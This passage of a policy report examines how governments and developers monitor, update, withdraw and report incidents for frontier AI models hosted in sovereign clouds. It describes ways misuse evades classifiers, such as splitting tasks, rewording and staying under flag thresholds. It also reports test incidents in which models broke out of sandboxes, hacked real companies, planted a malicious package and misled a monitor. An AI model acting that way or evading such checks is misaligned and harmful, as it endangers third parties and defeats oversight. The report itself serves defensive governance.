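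Vetting suits this model because the text of a request reveals little about its purpose, and the identity of the person asking is much better evidence. Mythos can find several minor weaknesses that together would let an attacker take over a system. A defender who wants to repair them and an intruder who wants to exploit them might type the same words. The volume of requests does not distinguish them either. At the contractor Booz Allen, one analyst used an earlier Mythos model to review eight production systems in twelve days, and a busy intruder might generate similar traffic.

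It is harder to tell who monitors users once they are verified. AWS requires customers to opt in to sharing their data with Anthropic, according to *Claude Mythos 5*, its page for that older model. But on its data retention page, AWS calls that setting obsolete, says it no longer shares any content, and lists only versions of Fable as needing review by AWS staff. One of the pages may be out of date. Mythos has fewer safeguards than Fable, so an agency that uses Mythos should ask AWS who reads the flagged requests.

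### What each kind of monitoring can miss

An automatic classifier inside the boundary can block a request without any person seeing it, even at an air-gapped site. OpenAI relies on such classifiers in its agreement with the Department of War. A classifier that judges each message separately misses a task split across several messages, and if nobody hears about the blocks, an attacker can keep rewording a request until it gets through. Software could suspend an account for a day after five blocked requests, still without anyone reading them. This would sometimes suspend a toxicologist doing legitimate work, so someone on site needs the authority to lift the suspension.

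Reviewers with security clearance can judge intent, which classifiers do badly. They might work for the developer, the operator or an independent body. A clearance doesn't show that someone can recognise a jailbreak, so reviewers from outside the developer need regular briefings on new attacks. Reviewers can also miss misuse because intelligence agencies divide secret work so that few people see the whole. A task spread over two projects may look innocent to the reviewer of each.

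The customer's own security staff are already entitled to see the data, and they can quickly find out things that outsiders cannot, such as whether an official who asks about nerve agents works on chemical defence. Anthropic's new safeguards depend on these staff, and Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer has to provide the people who review alerts. A ministry with too few analysts may leave alerts unread. A ministry also will not know that the same attacker has tried another government's system, and it has little incentive to tell a foreign company that one of its own officials misused the model.

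The developer could instead receive summary figures, such as the weekly number of alerts in each category. A sudden rise would prompt questions, and a fall to zero would suggest somebody had switched the classifier off. The developer could also arrange for test requests to be sent at random times and check that the figures rose by the right amount. But a total does not distinguish real misuse from false alarms, and one very serious case hardly changes it. An operator could also invent the figures unless the hardware signs them, much as it signs an attestation. Some governments will regard even totals as secret, since a jump in cyber alerts might reveal that an operation was about to begin. Broad categories and monthly reports would reveal less, but the developer would learn of problems later.

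Vetting users beforehand doesn't require reading the government's data. But it cannot stop an approved user who later changes sides, someone who steals an approved user's login, or a team that uses its access for a different purpose. For cybersecurity work, an agency could register the systems each team may examine. Software could then flag requests about any other system without having to infer the user's intent.

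Every deployment should include blocking and automatic suspension, because they expose nobody's data. If people are also allowed to read flagged requests, an independent team with security clearances is the best choice, since it has neither the developer's nor the government's conflict of interest. The developer should also get signed totals, mainly to confirm that the safeguards are still running. Vetting is worth the effort for models supplied with weaker safeguards.

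### How many flags reviewers would face

Suppose a national service handles a million requests a day and ten of them are misuse. A classifier detects 90% of the misuse and wrongly flags 0.1% of everything else. The number of flags each day is

10 × 0.9 + 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 9 + 1,000 = 1,009.

Fewer than 1% of the flags are real. If one reviewer can handle 100 flags a day, at just under five minutes each, the service needs about ten reviewers on duty. If it runs every day and each reviewer works 220 days a year, it must employ about 17 people (10 × 365 ÷ 220). All of them may need a security clearance and the right languages. A typical reviewer would see about one real case a day among a hundred false alarms, and people who do that for months tend to start dismissing flags out of habit.

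A second classifier could screen the flags before anyone reads them. If it discarded 95% of the false alarms and kept 90% of the real cases, reviewers would receive about 58 flags a day, eight of them real, which one person could manage. This assumes that the two classifiers make unrelated mistakes. Classifiers trained on similar examples tend to make the same mistakes, so the actual reduction in reviewers' work would be smaller.

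Counting flags by user helps more. Suppose the million requests come from 50,000 officials who each send 20 a day. Over 30 days, an innocent official sends 600 requests and sets off 0.6 false alarms on average. If false alarms strike at random, about 1,150 of the 50,000 officials will have three or more, but only about two will have six or more. Someone who sends ten harmful requests in the same month, each with a 90% chance of detection, will reach six flags more than 99% of the time. If reviewers investigated only users with at least six flags in 30 days, they would have a few people to look into each month instead of a thousand requests each day.

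This is a strong argument for keeping records, and the rule needs only a count for each user, not the text of their requests. But if the service has deleted the text, a reviewer who opens a suspicious case will have nothing to read. Storing only the flagged requests, about a thousandth of the traffic, would fix that.

The rule has weaknesses that the arithmetic doesn't account for. False alarms will be concentrated among certain users, since a virologist will trigger them every week and a tax inspector almost never. Someone who stops after five requests, or divides ten between two accounts, stays below the limit. If an attacker splits a task into innocent-looking steps, the chance of detecting each step will be far below 90%. Reviewers should still read every flag in the most serious categories, such as biological weapons, however few flags the user has.

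### When the government is the misuser

So far we have assumed that the customer wants to catch the misuser, but a government could order the misuse, for example by having a model sort protesters' messages by how disloyal they sound. The order might be lawful in that country and still break the developer's terms, such as OpenAI's red lines against persecution and mass surveillance.

When the government itself orders the misuse, review by the customer is useless because the alert goes to the organisation that gave the order. Vetting is little better, since the officials involved are genuine employees doing what their employer asked. A cleared reviewer who is a citizen of that country may go to prison for telling a foreign company about the misuse.

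The classifiers may not be designed to detect this kind of misuse either. Anthropic's examples of what its new safeguards screen for are signs of stolen credentials and attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities. A request to translate a message, summarise a file or list the people at a meeting would not trigger an alert, and should not, because police investigating a fraud make the same requests.

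Large-scale repression is easier to notice. A program that assessed a million citizens a day would double the traffic of the service in the example above, and most of its requests would be identical except for the name. Figures on each account's usage and the similarity of its requests would reveal this pattern without identifying anyone. In an AI Factory, AWS can presumably tell how busy the machines are even if it cannot read what they process.

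The companies have some power to respond. AWS may suspend a customer that breaks its terms or does not answer its questions about possible violations, but it sends those questions to the account's email address, which here belongs to the government under suspicion. OpenAI reserves the right to keep and read a particular customer's flagged content if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks, but it must first give written notice. A guilty government could then move its work elsewhere, though that would at least end the misuse of OpenAI's model. Neither company could use these powers against a government that runs the model on its own disconnected machines.

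Governments have a serious objection to sending any alerts abroad. Alerts about what officials ask a model reveal what the state is working on, and the CLOUD Act may let American authorities demand them. The alerts could instead go to a domestic body with the legal power to read secret material, such as an inspector general, a specialised court or a parliamentary committee, which would tell the developer only whether the ministry had broken the contract. This can work in a country where such bodies sometimes rule against the government and the government obeys. Elsewhere, the developer should assume that it will never hear about misuse that the government ordered.

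An AI company that can't see a government's data can still limit how much computing power the government gets. Ten thousand officials who each ask 20 questions a day need 200,000 answers. If the installation can produce 250,000 a day, a government using only the spare 50,000 would need 200 days to assess everyone in a country of ten million once, at one answer per person. Using the full capacity would cut that to 40 days, but officials would notice that they had lost access. The limit works best where an outside operator controls the machines, as AWS does in an AI Factory, because a government that runs its own can buy more chips. The limit would not protect a few hundred journalists or dissidents, because assessing their files would take only a small part of one day's capacity.

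## Updating, restricting and withdrawing a model the developer does not host

When monitoring or outside research reveals a new way to misuse a model, the developer has to change the model, limit what it can do or switch it off. The developer can often do this within hours in its own service. If the model runs in a national cloud, the developer has to send the change to an operator, who decides when to install it.

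### Why safeguards age

A classifier learns from examples of attacks, so it is weakest against attacks that nobody had thought of when the developer trained it. Developers retrain their classifiers as new jailbreaks spread. If a site still runs an old version, an attacker can look up methods that have stopped working elsewhere and use them there.

The model itself is harder to repair. Engineers can patch ordinary software, but they have to retrain an AI model to change it, which works on a different timescale and has less certain results, according to sworn testimony in April 2026 by Vincent Strubel, head of the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, transcribed in the Assemblée nationale's *Commission d’enquête sur les dépendances structurelles et les vulnérabilités systémiques* (2026). He said they often cannot tell whether a misbehaving model has been attacked or has malfunctioned. A developer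 that finds a flaw will therefore usually put a new filter or classifier around the model first and replace the model later. The replacement then needs the full set of tests for new weights.

A deployment also contains much ordinary software. Strubel said attackers exploit a third of newly published software vulnerabilities on the day they become public.

### How an update enters a partner's cloud

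S3NS, which runs Google's cloud technology in France and belongs mostly to the defence company Thales, offers the clearest public account of how a partner handles updates. According to Thales' *S3NS receives SecNumCloud qualification*, S3NS diverts every update from Google to a quarantine environment that holds no customer data. Automated tools take each program apart, check it against security criteria and compare its behaviour with the previous version's. S3NS can then install the update where customers will use it or refuse it. Strubel added that S3NS staff can read Google's source code, but acknowledged that this does not reveal every flaw.

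The volume of updates limits how closely anyone can look. Thales puts it at five million components a year, or

5,000,000 ÷ 365 ≈ 13,700 a day,

for a company with nearly 200 employees. People can examine only a tiny fraction of these, so the inspection depends almost entirely on the automated tools.

Neither Thales nor Strubel said how long an update stays in quarantine. The nearest public figure is for new services. *S3NS & Sovereignty* (Patience, 2026) reports that S3NS expects to offer a new service about a month after Google delivers it, down from about six months. A security fix presumably moves faster because it changes a service that ANSSI has already approved.

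Some delay in installing updates is worthwhile, because a quarantine might catch a faulty update or malicious code before it reaches a ministry. Strubel described both problems: a faulty update to a popular security product disabled millions of computers shortly before the Paris Olympics, and attackers have planted malicious code in open-source components.

S3NS's methods suit programs better than models, because inspecting a model's weights will not show which requests it refuses. To judge a new model, S3NS would have to test it with harmful requests and employ people who can assess the answers. It has not yet had to do this for Google's Gemini, because its plans for late 2026 included only open models, with Gemini to follow later.

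### What SecNumCloud demands of the operator

SecNumCloud is ANSSI's security qualification for cloud services. An order has required it for the French state's sensitive data since late August 2026 (Boero, 2026, *Le géant français OVHcloud décroche la prestigieuse qualification SecNumCloud*). S3NS obtained the qualification in December 2025.

The operator must be European and subject to European law. It may use foreign technology if it controls that technology itself. According to Forrester's *S3NS Summit Highlights Sovereignty And Trusted Cloud Progress*, a single shareholder from outside the EU may hold at most 24% of the capital or votes, and all such shareholders together at most 39%. Thales adds that ANSSI checks who the administrators are, where they work, which subcontractors the operator uses and how it manages incidents. Administrators need dedicated, isolated workstations, and customers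 must be able to take their data elsewhere. ANSSI's scheme includes an annual audit and a comprehensive review every three years. Patience counts 276 requirements, while Strubel counts 1,200 checkpoints, presumably because many requirements involve several checks.

Strubel told the Assemblée nationale that SecNumCloud requires the cloud operator to protect data from everyone else but does not protect the data from the operator itself. He also considers confidential computing too unreliable to remove the need to trust the operator. Like the data, a model's weights would be well guarded against outsiders but within the operator's reach. None of the requirements that Strubel and Thales described covers how a model behaves or how soon the operator must install a safety fix. The qualification is therefore good evidence about staff and procedures, but a reviewer needs separate evidence about the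 safety stack.

Bleu, a joint venture between Orange and Capgemini, offers Microsoft's technology from French data centres. Bleu's own staff run the data centres around the clock, separately from Microsoft's cloud, according to Orange Business' *Cloud de confiance*. *Le cloud Bleu est là* (Clapaud, 2026) reported in October that Bleu had become generally available with several dozen services. It is less clear how Bleu vets Microsoft's updates. Strubel remarked that French administrations install Microsoft's ordinary updates almost automatically, with far less scrutiny than S3NS gives Google's.

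### OpenAI for Germany

In September 2025, OpenAI and the German software company SAP announced OpenAI for Germany, a service for millions of public employees (OpenAI, 2025). They planned to launch it in 2026 on Delos Cloud, an SAP subsidiary that uses Microsoft Azure technology. SAP also planned to expand Delos to 4,000 AI chips. As of December 2026, neither company appears to have announced a launch.

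Delos has taken a long time to build. In September 2024, Delos Cloud's *Erste Souveräne Cloud-Plattform für die deutsche Verwaltung auf der Zielgeraden* (2024) described the platform as nearly finished. In July 2026, an analysis by btw.media found several pilot customers, including a theatre in Stuttgart that was trying out Microsoft Office. OpenAI's service may also be in a pilot, but it does not yet provide evidence of how updates work in practice.

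If OpenAI retrained a classifier for the German service, the update would probably pass to Microsoft, then to Delos, and finally to staff of Arvato Systems, the contractor that helps run the platform. adesso, a company that sells Delos services, advertises that German authorities supervise software updates. But btw.media says customers still need to ask which team can delay or reject an update from Microsoft. Public accounts don't make clear who would inspect OpenAI's classifier or how long that would take.

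european.cloud's *Delos Cloud* describes the platform as able to keep working without updates in a crisis. That is a clear advantage for email or a database. A chatbot would keep working too, but with a classifier that became easier to evade every month.

### What a delay costs

Suppose a new jailbreak works on the same model at three sites, and the developer releases a fix today. At each site, people make ten harmful requests a day, and half succeed. The delays below are assumptions.

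| Where the model runs | Wait for the fix | Harmful answers before it arrives |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own service | None | 0 |
| A partner's cloud that vets each update | 14 days | 70 |
| A site that imports updates every quarter | Up to 90 days, 45 on average | Up to 450, 225 on average |

The delays also overlap. If the developer fixes a serious flaw every 30 days on average, at random times, the vetted cloud has at least one known but unfixed flaw for

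1 − e^(−14/30) ≈ 37% of the time.

For the quarterly site, averaging over the days since the last import gives

1 − (30/90) × (1 − e^(−90/30)) ≈ 68%.

The quarterly site would therefore spend about two-thirds of the year with a hole that the developer had already closed in its own service.

A separate, faster route for classifier updates would remove most of this difference. A classifier is much smaller than the model, and a technician can carry one into an air-gapped site on a disc. The operator could run the new classifier alongside the old one and block a request if either flags it. A badly trained update might then cause extra false alarms but could not let more harmful requests through, so it would be safer to install after a short inspection. If the operator needed two days, the site in the example would produce ten harmful answers instead of 225. Engineers would still have to check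 the file for malicious code.

However, the operator's right to refuse updates needs a limit. Officials may dislike a stricter classifier because it interrupts their work, and an operator that wants to please them could leave it in quarantine indefinitely. The contract should let the developer restrict the affected function if a safety update is not running by the deadline.

### The withdrawals of June 2026

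*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), a draft paper from the University of Surrey, describes how the US government restricted two models at short notice. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before the company supplied Mythos or Fable to any foreign person anywhere. It did so reportedly because someone had bypassed the guardrails, which exposed the models' full ability to find software vulnerabilities and write code to exploit them.

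The order also applied to foreigners living legally in the United States. A company can usually tell which country a user is in from their internet connection, but not their nationality. Anthropic said it could not reliably apply the restriction, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026), and switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Businesses that had built the models into their work had to stop in the middle of tasks. Government users in allied countries lost access without warning, and their contracts gave them no remedy.

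On 26 June a second letter exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos. The same day, news emerged that OpenAI was limiting the release of a new model to the United States. Limiting access by country is much easier than limiting it by nationality, but it would not by itself satisfy an order like the one Anthropic received.

Fable returned to international users on 1 July with tighter guardrails, 19 days after the first letter. The US government kept a say in who could use the strongest models. In *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, Constantin (2026) cited a CNBC report that Anthropic and OpenAI needed government approval for the partners in their restricted-access programmes. The White House said participation was voluntary, but CNBC's sources disputed this.

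According to Woodward and Rogoyski, this was the first time the United States had enforced export controls on access to a running model. Previously, a foreigner's remote use of American software had not generally counted as an export.

A ministry with its own copy of Fable could probably have kept using it, because Anthropic would have had no way to turn it off. But the copy would still have had the flaw, and Anthropic would probably have needed a licence to send a repaired version. Even if permission had come immediately, under the delays assumed above the guardrails released on 1 July would have reached a vetted cloud on 15 July and a site updated quarterly as late as 29 September.

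### The dispute over kill switches

Governments that depend on foreign suppliers call this power a kill switch. After the June order, the French president warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight. The US government had published no criteria for the decision and at first made no exception for allies. Strubel had argued in April that legal powers of this kind exist to be used, and that a country choosing technology for 20 or 30 years cannot assume its alliances will stay the same. Woodward and Rogoyski point to satellite navigation, where even the possibility that the United States might deny its GPS signal led its European allies to pay for Galileo. Businesses worry too, and SAP's finance chief told Reuters in October that export controls were shaping what customers ask for, according to EconoTimes' *SAP Clients Weigh AI Model Origins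 as Governance Questions Grow*.

The same episode is also the basis for the case for keeping the switch. If the reports are right, the order responded to the kind of flaw that makes a developer most need the power to recall a model. A jailbroken model that can break into hospital networks is dangerous every day it runs, and many of its victims may live in countries that had no part in the deployment. A ministry suffers all the disruption of an outage but only a small part of the harm from such attacks, so it is likely to keep a dangerous model running too long. An American official has the opposite incentive, because foreign ministries suffer much of the disruption from a shutdown.

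A government that runs a service locally still depends on its supplier for updates. Strubel told the Assemblée nationale that Google cannot switch off S3NS, because Google plays no part in running it day to day. But he said that a long interruption in updates would be a major problem for any cloud, and that if Europe lost them altogether, the situation would quickly become untenable. If the supplier cut off support, a locally run service would therefore fail gradually rather than at once, which may give a ministry the months it needs to move to another system.

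European operators have begun to prepare for a cut-off. Delos Cloud (2025) announced an alliance with Bleu for crises in Europe and a separate agreement with Microsoft on keeping services running if sanctions restrict Microsoft's cloud. The Microsoft agreement does not bind OpenAI, so OpenAI for Germany would need its own.

### Open weights as an alternative

A government can avoid the switch by using a model with published weights. This may also be the practical choice for sensitive work in France, because S3NS planned to offer open models before Gemini. Germany has supported domestic alternatives with mixed results. *AI made in Germany* (2026) reports that a research consortium there has built Soofi S, which runs on companies' own hardware. But Gerke reports in *Rahmenvertrag vom Tisch* that the government has withdrawn from a project with SAP and the French developer Mistral.

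Open models are now dangerous enough that it matters whether a developer can recall them. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a British and American government assessment of Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack, and Moonshot cannot recall the copies that people have downloaded.

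A ministry that adopts an open model takes over the developer's safety work. It has to track new jailbreaks, retrain classifiers and test each change, or pay someone else to do it. That is realistic for a country with a strong AI security institute, but a small country may end up with a model that nobody maintains or can switch off.

The ministry still depends on the developer for better models. Woodward and Rogoyski note that China could restrict its companies' future releases, which would leave existing users with their current copies and no newer models to replace them. An open model is therefore more useful as insurance than as a complete substitute, unless the government can afford to keep improving it.

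### Compromises

The short-lived keys that guard against theft also let the developer withdraw a model by declining to renew its key. Google's on-premises version of Gemini shuts down after 30 minutes without contact, so Google can recall it almost immediately, but the customer has almost no protection against an American order to cut it off. A 90-day key would give the customer more protection, but a dangerous copy could keep running for up to three months after the developer decided to withdraw it.

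If the server renews a 90-day key only when it expires, a ministry that loses its supplier may have between 0 and 90 days left, or 45 on average. If the server collects a new 90-day key every day, the ministry always has at least 89 days left. A dangerous model would also keep running until its key expired, so keys should expire quickly for a model like Mythos and can last much longer for one that could do little harm. Expiring keys don't work if the operator can extract the decrypted weights from the hardware.

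Renewal could also require signatures from two of three parties: the developer, the government and an arbiter both trust. If the United States ordered the developer to stop the model, the government and the arbiter could still approve renewal, but the government alone could not keep a dangerous model running. This is only a proposal, and an American developer might need a licence to agree to it.

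The parties can agree in advance on the grounds for a withdrawal and the notice each one requires. The periods below are suggestions.

| Reason | Notice | What the ministry can use meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers are using a flaw to cause severe harm | None | The fallback model |
| The developer has found a serious flaw, with no sign of attacks | 7 days | The current model with the risky function switched off |
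| A government orders the developer to stop | As much as the law allows | The current model until its key expires, if the law permits, then the fallback |
| The developer is retiring an old version | 180 days | The old and new versions side by side |

Switching off one function will often be enough. If a jailbreak lets users get hacking help from a model, code execution can be switched off for a week while the ministry continues to use the model to translate letters.

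A fallback model is an older or weaker model that is already installed, has passed the same tests and needs no renewal. The developer gives up the ability to withdraw it, so it must be a model whose misuse would do little harm. The letter of 12 June covered only Anthropic's two most advanced models, so customers who had an older Claude ready could presumably have kept working. A wider order would have stopped the older models too, and an open model or one from another country protects better against that risk. The ministry has to pay for the testing and the spare capacity, and staff should practise the switch before they need it.

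A contract with a developer cannot override an order from the developer's government. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore recommend that dependent countries negotiate guarantees of access with the governments that control the models. The exemptions of 26 June show that the US government can grant such guarantees to partners it trusts. A country that cannot get a guarantee for new models should at least ask for one that covers safety updates, so that an export order does not prevent a developer from repairing a model already in use.

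## Reporting incidents across developer, operator and government

Nobody can repair or withdraw a model until someone knows there is a problem. At a government site, four kinds of event should count as incidents: someone steals the weights, someone uses the model dangerously, the model acts outside the limits of its task, or staff find a safeguard switched off. Switching off a safeguard may not have harmed anyone, but staff still have to find out what the model answered while the safeguard was off.

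The operator will usually see an incident first, and the government may classify what the operator saw. The developer has the legal duty to report the incident but may not know it happened.

### Definitions and deadlines

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds of "critical safety incident". The first is unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury. The second is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, where a catastrophic risk is one of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The third is a loss of control that causes death or injury. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and demonstrates a materially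 higher catastrophic risk.

The amended version of New York's RAISE Act, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, uses the same four definitions. In both states, the theft of a model's weights does not have to be reported if it has not yet led to anyone being hurt.

The EU's code of practice is stricter about theft. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* sets a deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of weights, even if nobody is hurt. It defines theft of weights as access or transfer by the model itself or by "an unauthorised actor". A government that makes an extra copy in its own building could count as one, depending on what the developer authorised, so the contract should list the permitted copies. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the code is voluntary and that developers may show in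 other ways that they comply with the AI Act.

| Rule | Report due | The clock starts when the developer | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, in force | 15 days | discovers the incident | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe so | An office in New York's Department of Financial Services |
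| Both state laws, if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | discovers the danger | A suitable authority, such as the police |
| EU code | 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | becomes aware of its model's involvement | The EU's AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |

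None of these rules requires a report merely because someone switched off a classifier. Under the EU code, that would count as a near miss if it could have led to a serious incident, but the code calls for near-miss data only when the near miss may be connected to an incident the developer is already reporting. The parties therefore have to require such reports in their contract.

California's report gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of the model. The state's online portal, described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, accepts confidential reports from developers and the public. The EU code calls for more detail, including the chain of events, the harm and the developer's response, but it lets the developer record what it does not yet know.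 Updates are due at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution.

### Secrecy and the developer's clock

Every deadline in the table is counted from when the developer learns something about an incident. A developer that never hears about a theft cannot miss a deadline, so these rules give it little reason to insist on being told. New York's wording at least prevents a developer from delaying the deadline by putting off a formal decision that an incident occurred.

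The EU code partly addresses the problem. Developers who follow it must check sources such as police and media reports, and tell downstream companies and users how to report incidents. The code also warns that evidence may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time a developer learns of an incident, but it does not oblige a ministry to keep or share that evidence.

SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between the developer and a US federal body. It makes no such exception for other governments, so a developer bound by a foreign secrecy law might have to break one law to obey the other. A foreign ministry also has reason to worry about who will see a report. California exempts incident reports from public records requests, but its officials may share them with the US federal government after considering risks such as those to national security.

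A secrecy clause in the contract can break California law. A developer may not sign a contract that prevents employees responsible for addressing these risks from reporting a specific and substantial catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general or a federal authority. The rule applies only to developers, so it does not stop a national partner from dismissing its own engineer for using the public portal.

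Research offers limited help with this problem. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine safety-critical industries but leaves out security incidents in which outsiders compromise a model.

### Models that entered real systems during tests

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. The models then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. The disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records, where it eventually found four incidents.

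*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September, describes all four incidents. Each happened in an exercise built by the security company Irregular, in which Claude had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The instructions told Claude it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open. The models also ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic adds to released versions.

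- **Claude Opus 4.7** attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. It took credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data.
- **Claude Mythos 5** published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen real systems ran it during the hour or so before PyPI's automatic security removed it. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from it to enter the company's database.
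- **An internal research model** scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.
- **An early version of Claude Opus 4.6** broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

Anthropic found the first three cases by searching test transcripts, which record what a model reasoned and did. According to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began reviewing 141,006 test runs on 23 July and identified all three incidents the next day. The earliest dated from April and had gone unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic notified the affected organisations on 27 July, and neither of the two it could reach had detected the intrusion.

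The Opus 4.6 incident happened in January and went unnoticed for six to eight months. In July, Anthropic used an AI agent to search for the relevant transcripts, but the agent missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff found those runs in August while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A simple scan for signs of internet access selected 9.2 million of them, about 2%. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

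Anthropic's explanation also changed. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because the models had apparently believed they were in a simulation. By September it had re-run Mythos 5 from several points in the transcript with altered evidence. Stronger evidence that the internet was real did not meaningfully change the model's behavior until that evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. An early incident report can be honest and still wrong about the cause, and correcting this one required the complete transcript and the same version of the model.

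On the published facts, none of the four incidents seems to meet California's definition. Anthropic reported no injuries and found no attempt to conceal evidence. The EU code's five-day rule fits better because it covers cyberattacks. If the code applies to such tests and the breaches were serious enough, the first report on the three cases identified on 24 July was due by 29 July. Public accounts don't show whether Anthropic filed one.

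### Whether a government site would have found them

Anthropic held the transcripts for all four incidents. Applying these cases to a government site requires inference, because a national cyber agency could run the same models on machines whose logs Anthropic could not read.

The April-to-July cases would probably have stayed hidden. Anthropic could have asked the agency to search its records after OpenAI's disclosure, but this would have worked only if the agency had kept the transcripts, had a suitable search tool and was willing to share the result. The victims Anthropic reached had noticed nothing, so they would not have complained. Although PyPI did remove the malicious package, an investigator who traced it would have reached the agency's network but not necessarily the model.

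The January case would have been even less likely to surface. Anthropic missed it in a first search and found it only because it was later preparing records for an outside investigator. An agency that had completed one search would have had little reason to start another.

How long the site kept its logs would also matter. Under a 30-day limit like the one for Claude Fable, the site would have deleted the January transcripts by early March and the April ones by the end of May.

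Anthropic found that Fable 5's live cybersecurity classifiers would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth, but a cyber agency is the customer most likely to get an exemption from them. Having another AI model review the records afterwards is less reliable. One such monitor that Anthropic tested would have missed the Mythos 5 case because Mythos 5's reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated. A site should therefore keep network logs as well as transcripts, since a logged connection to an outside address is evidence regardless of the model's reasoning.

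An air gap would have prevented all four incidents, provided it was real. Anthropic and Irregular both thought these machines had no internet access.

Governments sometimes report such incidents themselves. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions that on 4 August Britain's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's tests, for which it had deliberately given the model internet access. This is encouraging, but the institute exists to find and publicise such behaviour, while an intelligence service has much stronger reasons not to report it.

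### The Commission's inquiries

The European Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information, after its AI Office judged the documents they had disclosed voluntarily to be insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and "monitoring how models are used". Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) relays this from Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

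Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal proceedings could open that month, though the decision might slip into January (Faisal, 2026, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

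*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents, with some arguing that its research exemption excludes them. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing "in real world conditions". Anthropic ran these exercises as part of its regular testing before release, which supports the exemption. However, the models attacked real companies, and the EU code calls for developers to manage risks during development too. The exception for real-world testing seems meant for planned field trials, so it is not a clear fit for an accidental internet connection.

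If the exemption covers a government's trial of an unreleased model, the AI Act may not require a report even when the model attacks somebody. California requires developers to report any critical safety incident involving their frontier models, whether or not the models are on sale. The contract's reporting terms should apply from the first delivery, including pilots, to avoid the gap in Europe.

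The Commission's requests also go to the developer, which can hand over only the records it holds. In a sovereign deployment, a ministry may hold the useful records.

### A suspected theft, day by day

Suppose a national partner runs a model at a site in the EU, and the developer follows the EU code. On day 0, the partner finds that a drive holding decrypted weights is missing. Assume the contract requires the partner to notify the developer within 24 hours, and the government takes ten days to review information for secrecy.

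The result depends on whether the partner notifies the developer before or after the secrecy review.

| Day | The partner notifies the developer first | The government reviews first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The partner finds the drive missing. | The partner finds the drive missing. |
| 1 | The partner tells the developer in confidence. The EU clock starts, and so does the secrecy review. | The secrecy review starts. The partner misses its contractual deadline, and the developer knows nothing. |
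| 6 | The developer's report is due, but it may not release any information. **It misses the deadline.** | Nothing is due. |
| 11 | The review ends, and the developer reports five days late. | The review ends, and the partner tells the developer. The EU clock starts. |
| 16 | | The developer's report is due. |

The developer breaks the EU deadline if the partner informs it promptly, but breaks no deadline if the partner stays silent, even though the AI Office may then hear about the theft five days later. The partner's silence breaks its contract, but the developer may be reluctant to complain about a delay that kept it from missing the deadline.

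No state report is due yet, because nobody has been hurt. Now suppose the partner notified the developer first, and on day 3 the developer learns that someone has used the stolen copy in a cyberattack that injured a hospital patient. Suppose also that the RAISE Act is in force and applies to the model. New York's report is then due on day 6 and California's on day 18. If the developer waits for a review that ends on day 11, it will file New York's report five days late but still have a week to file California's. If more patients are in immediate danger, both states require the developer to alert a suitable authority by day 4.

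The time available for a secrecy review is the legal deadline minus the time the developer needs to prepare its report. If preparation takes one day, the review can last

5 − 1 = 4 days under the EU code's rule for stolen weights, and

3 − 1 = 2 days under New York's law.

A 48-hour limit would therefore satisfy both, provided the review starts as soon as the developer's reporting period does. That is too long for the 24-hour rule or the EU's two-day rule on critical infrastructure, so the most urgent incidents need a faster procedure.

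### An arrangement that can meet the deadlines

The parties should agree on severity levels before delivery, so that they don't have to negotiate an incident's severity during an emergency. The levels and times below are suggestions.

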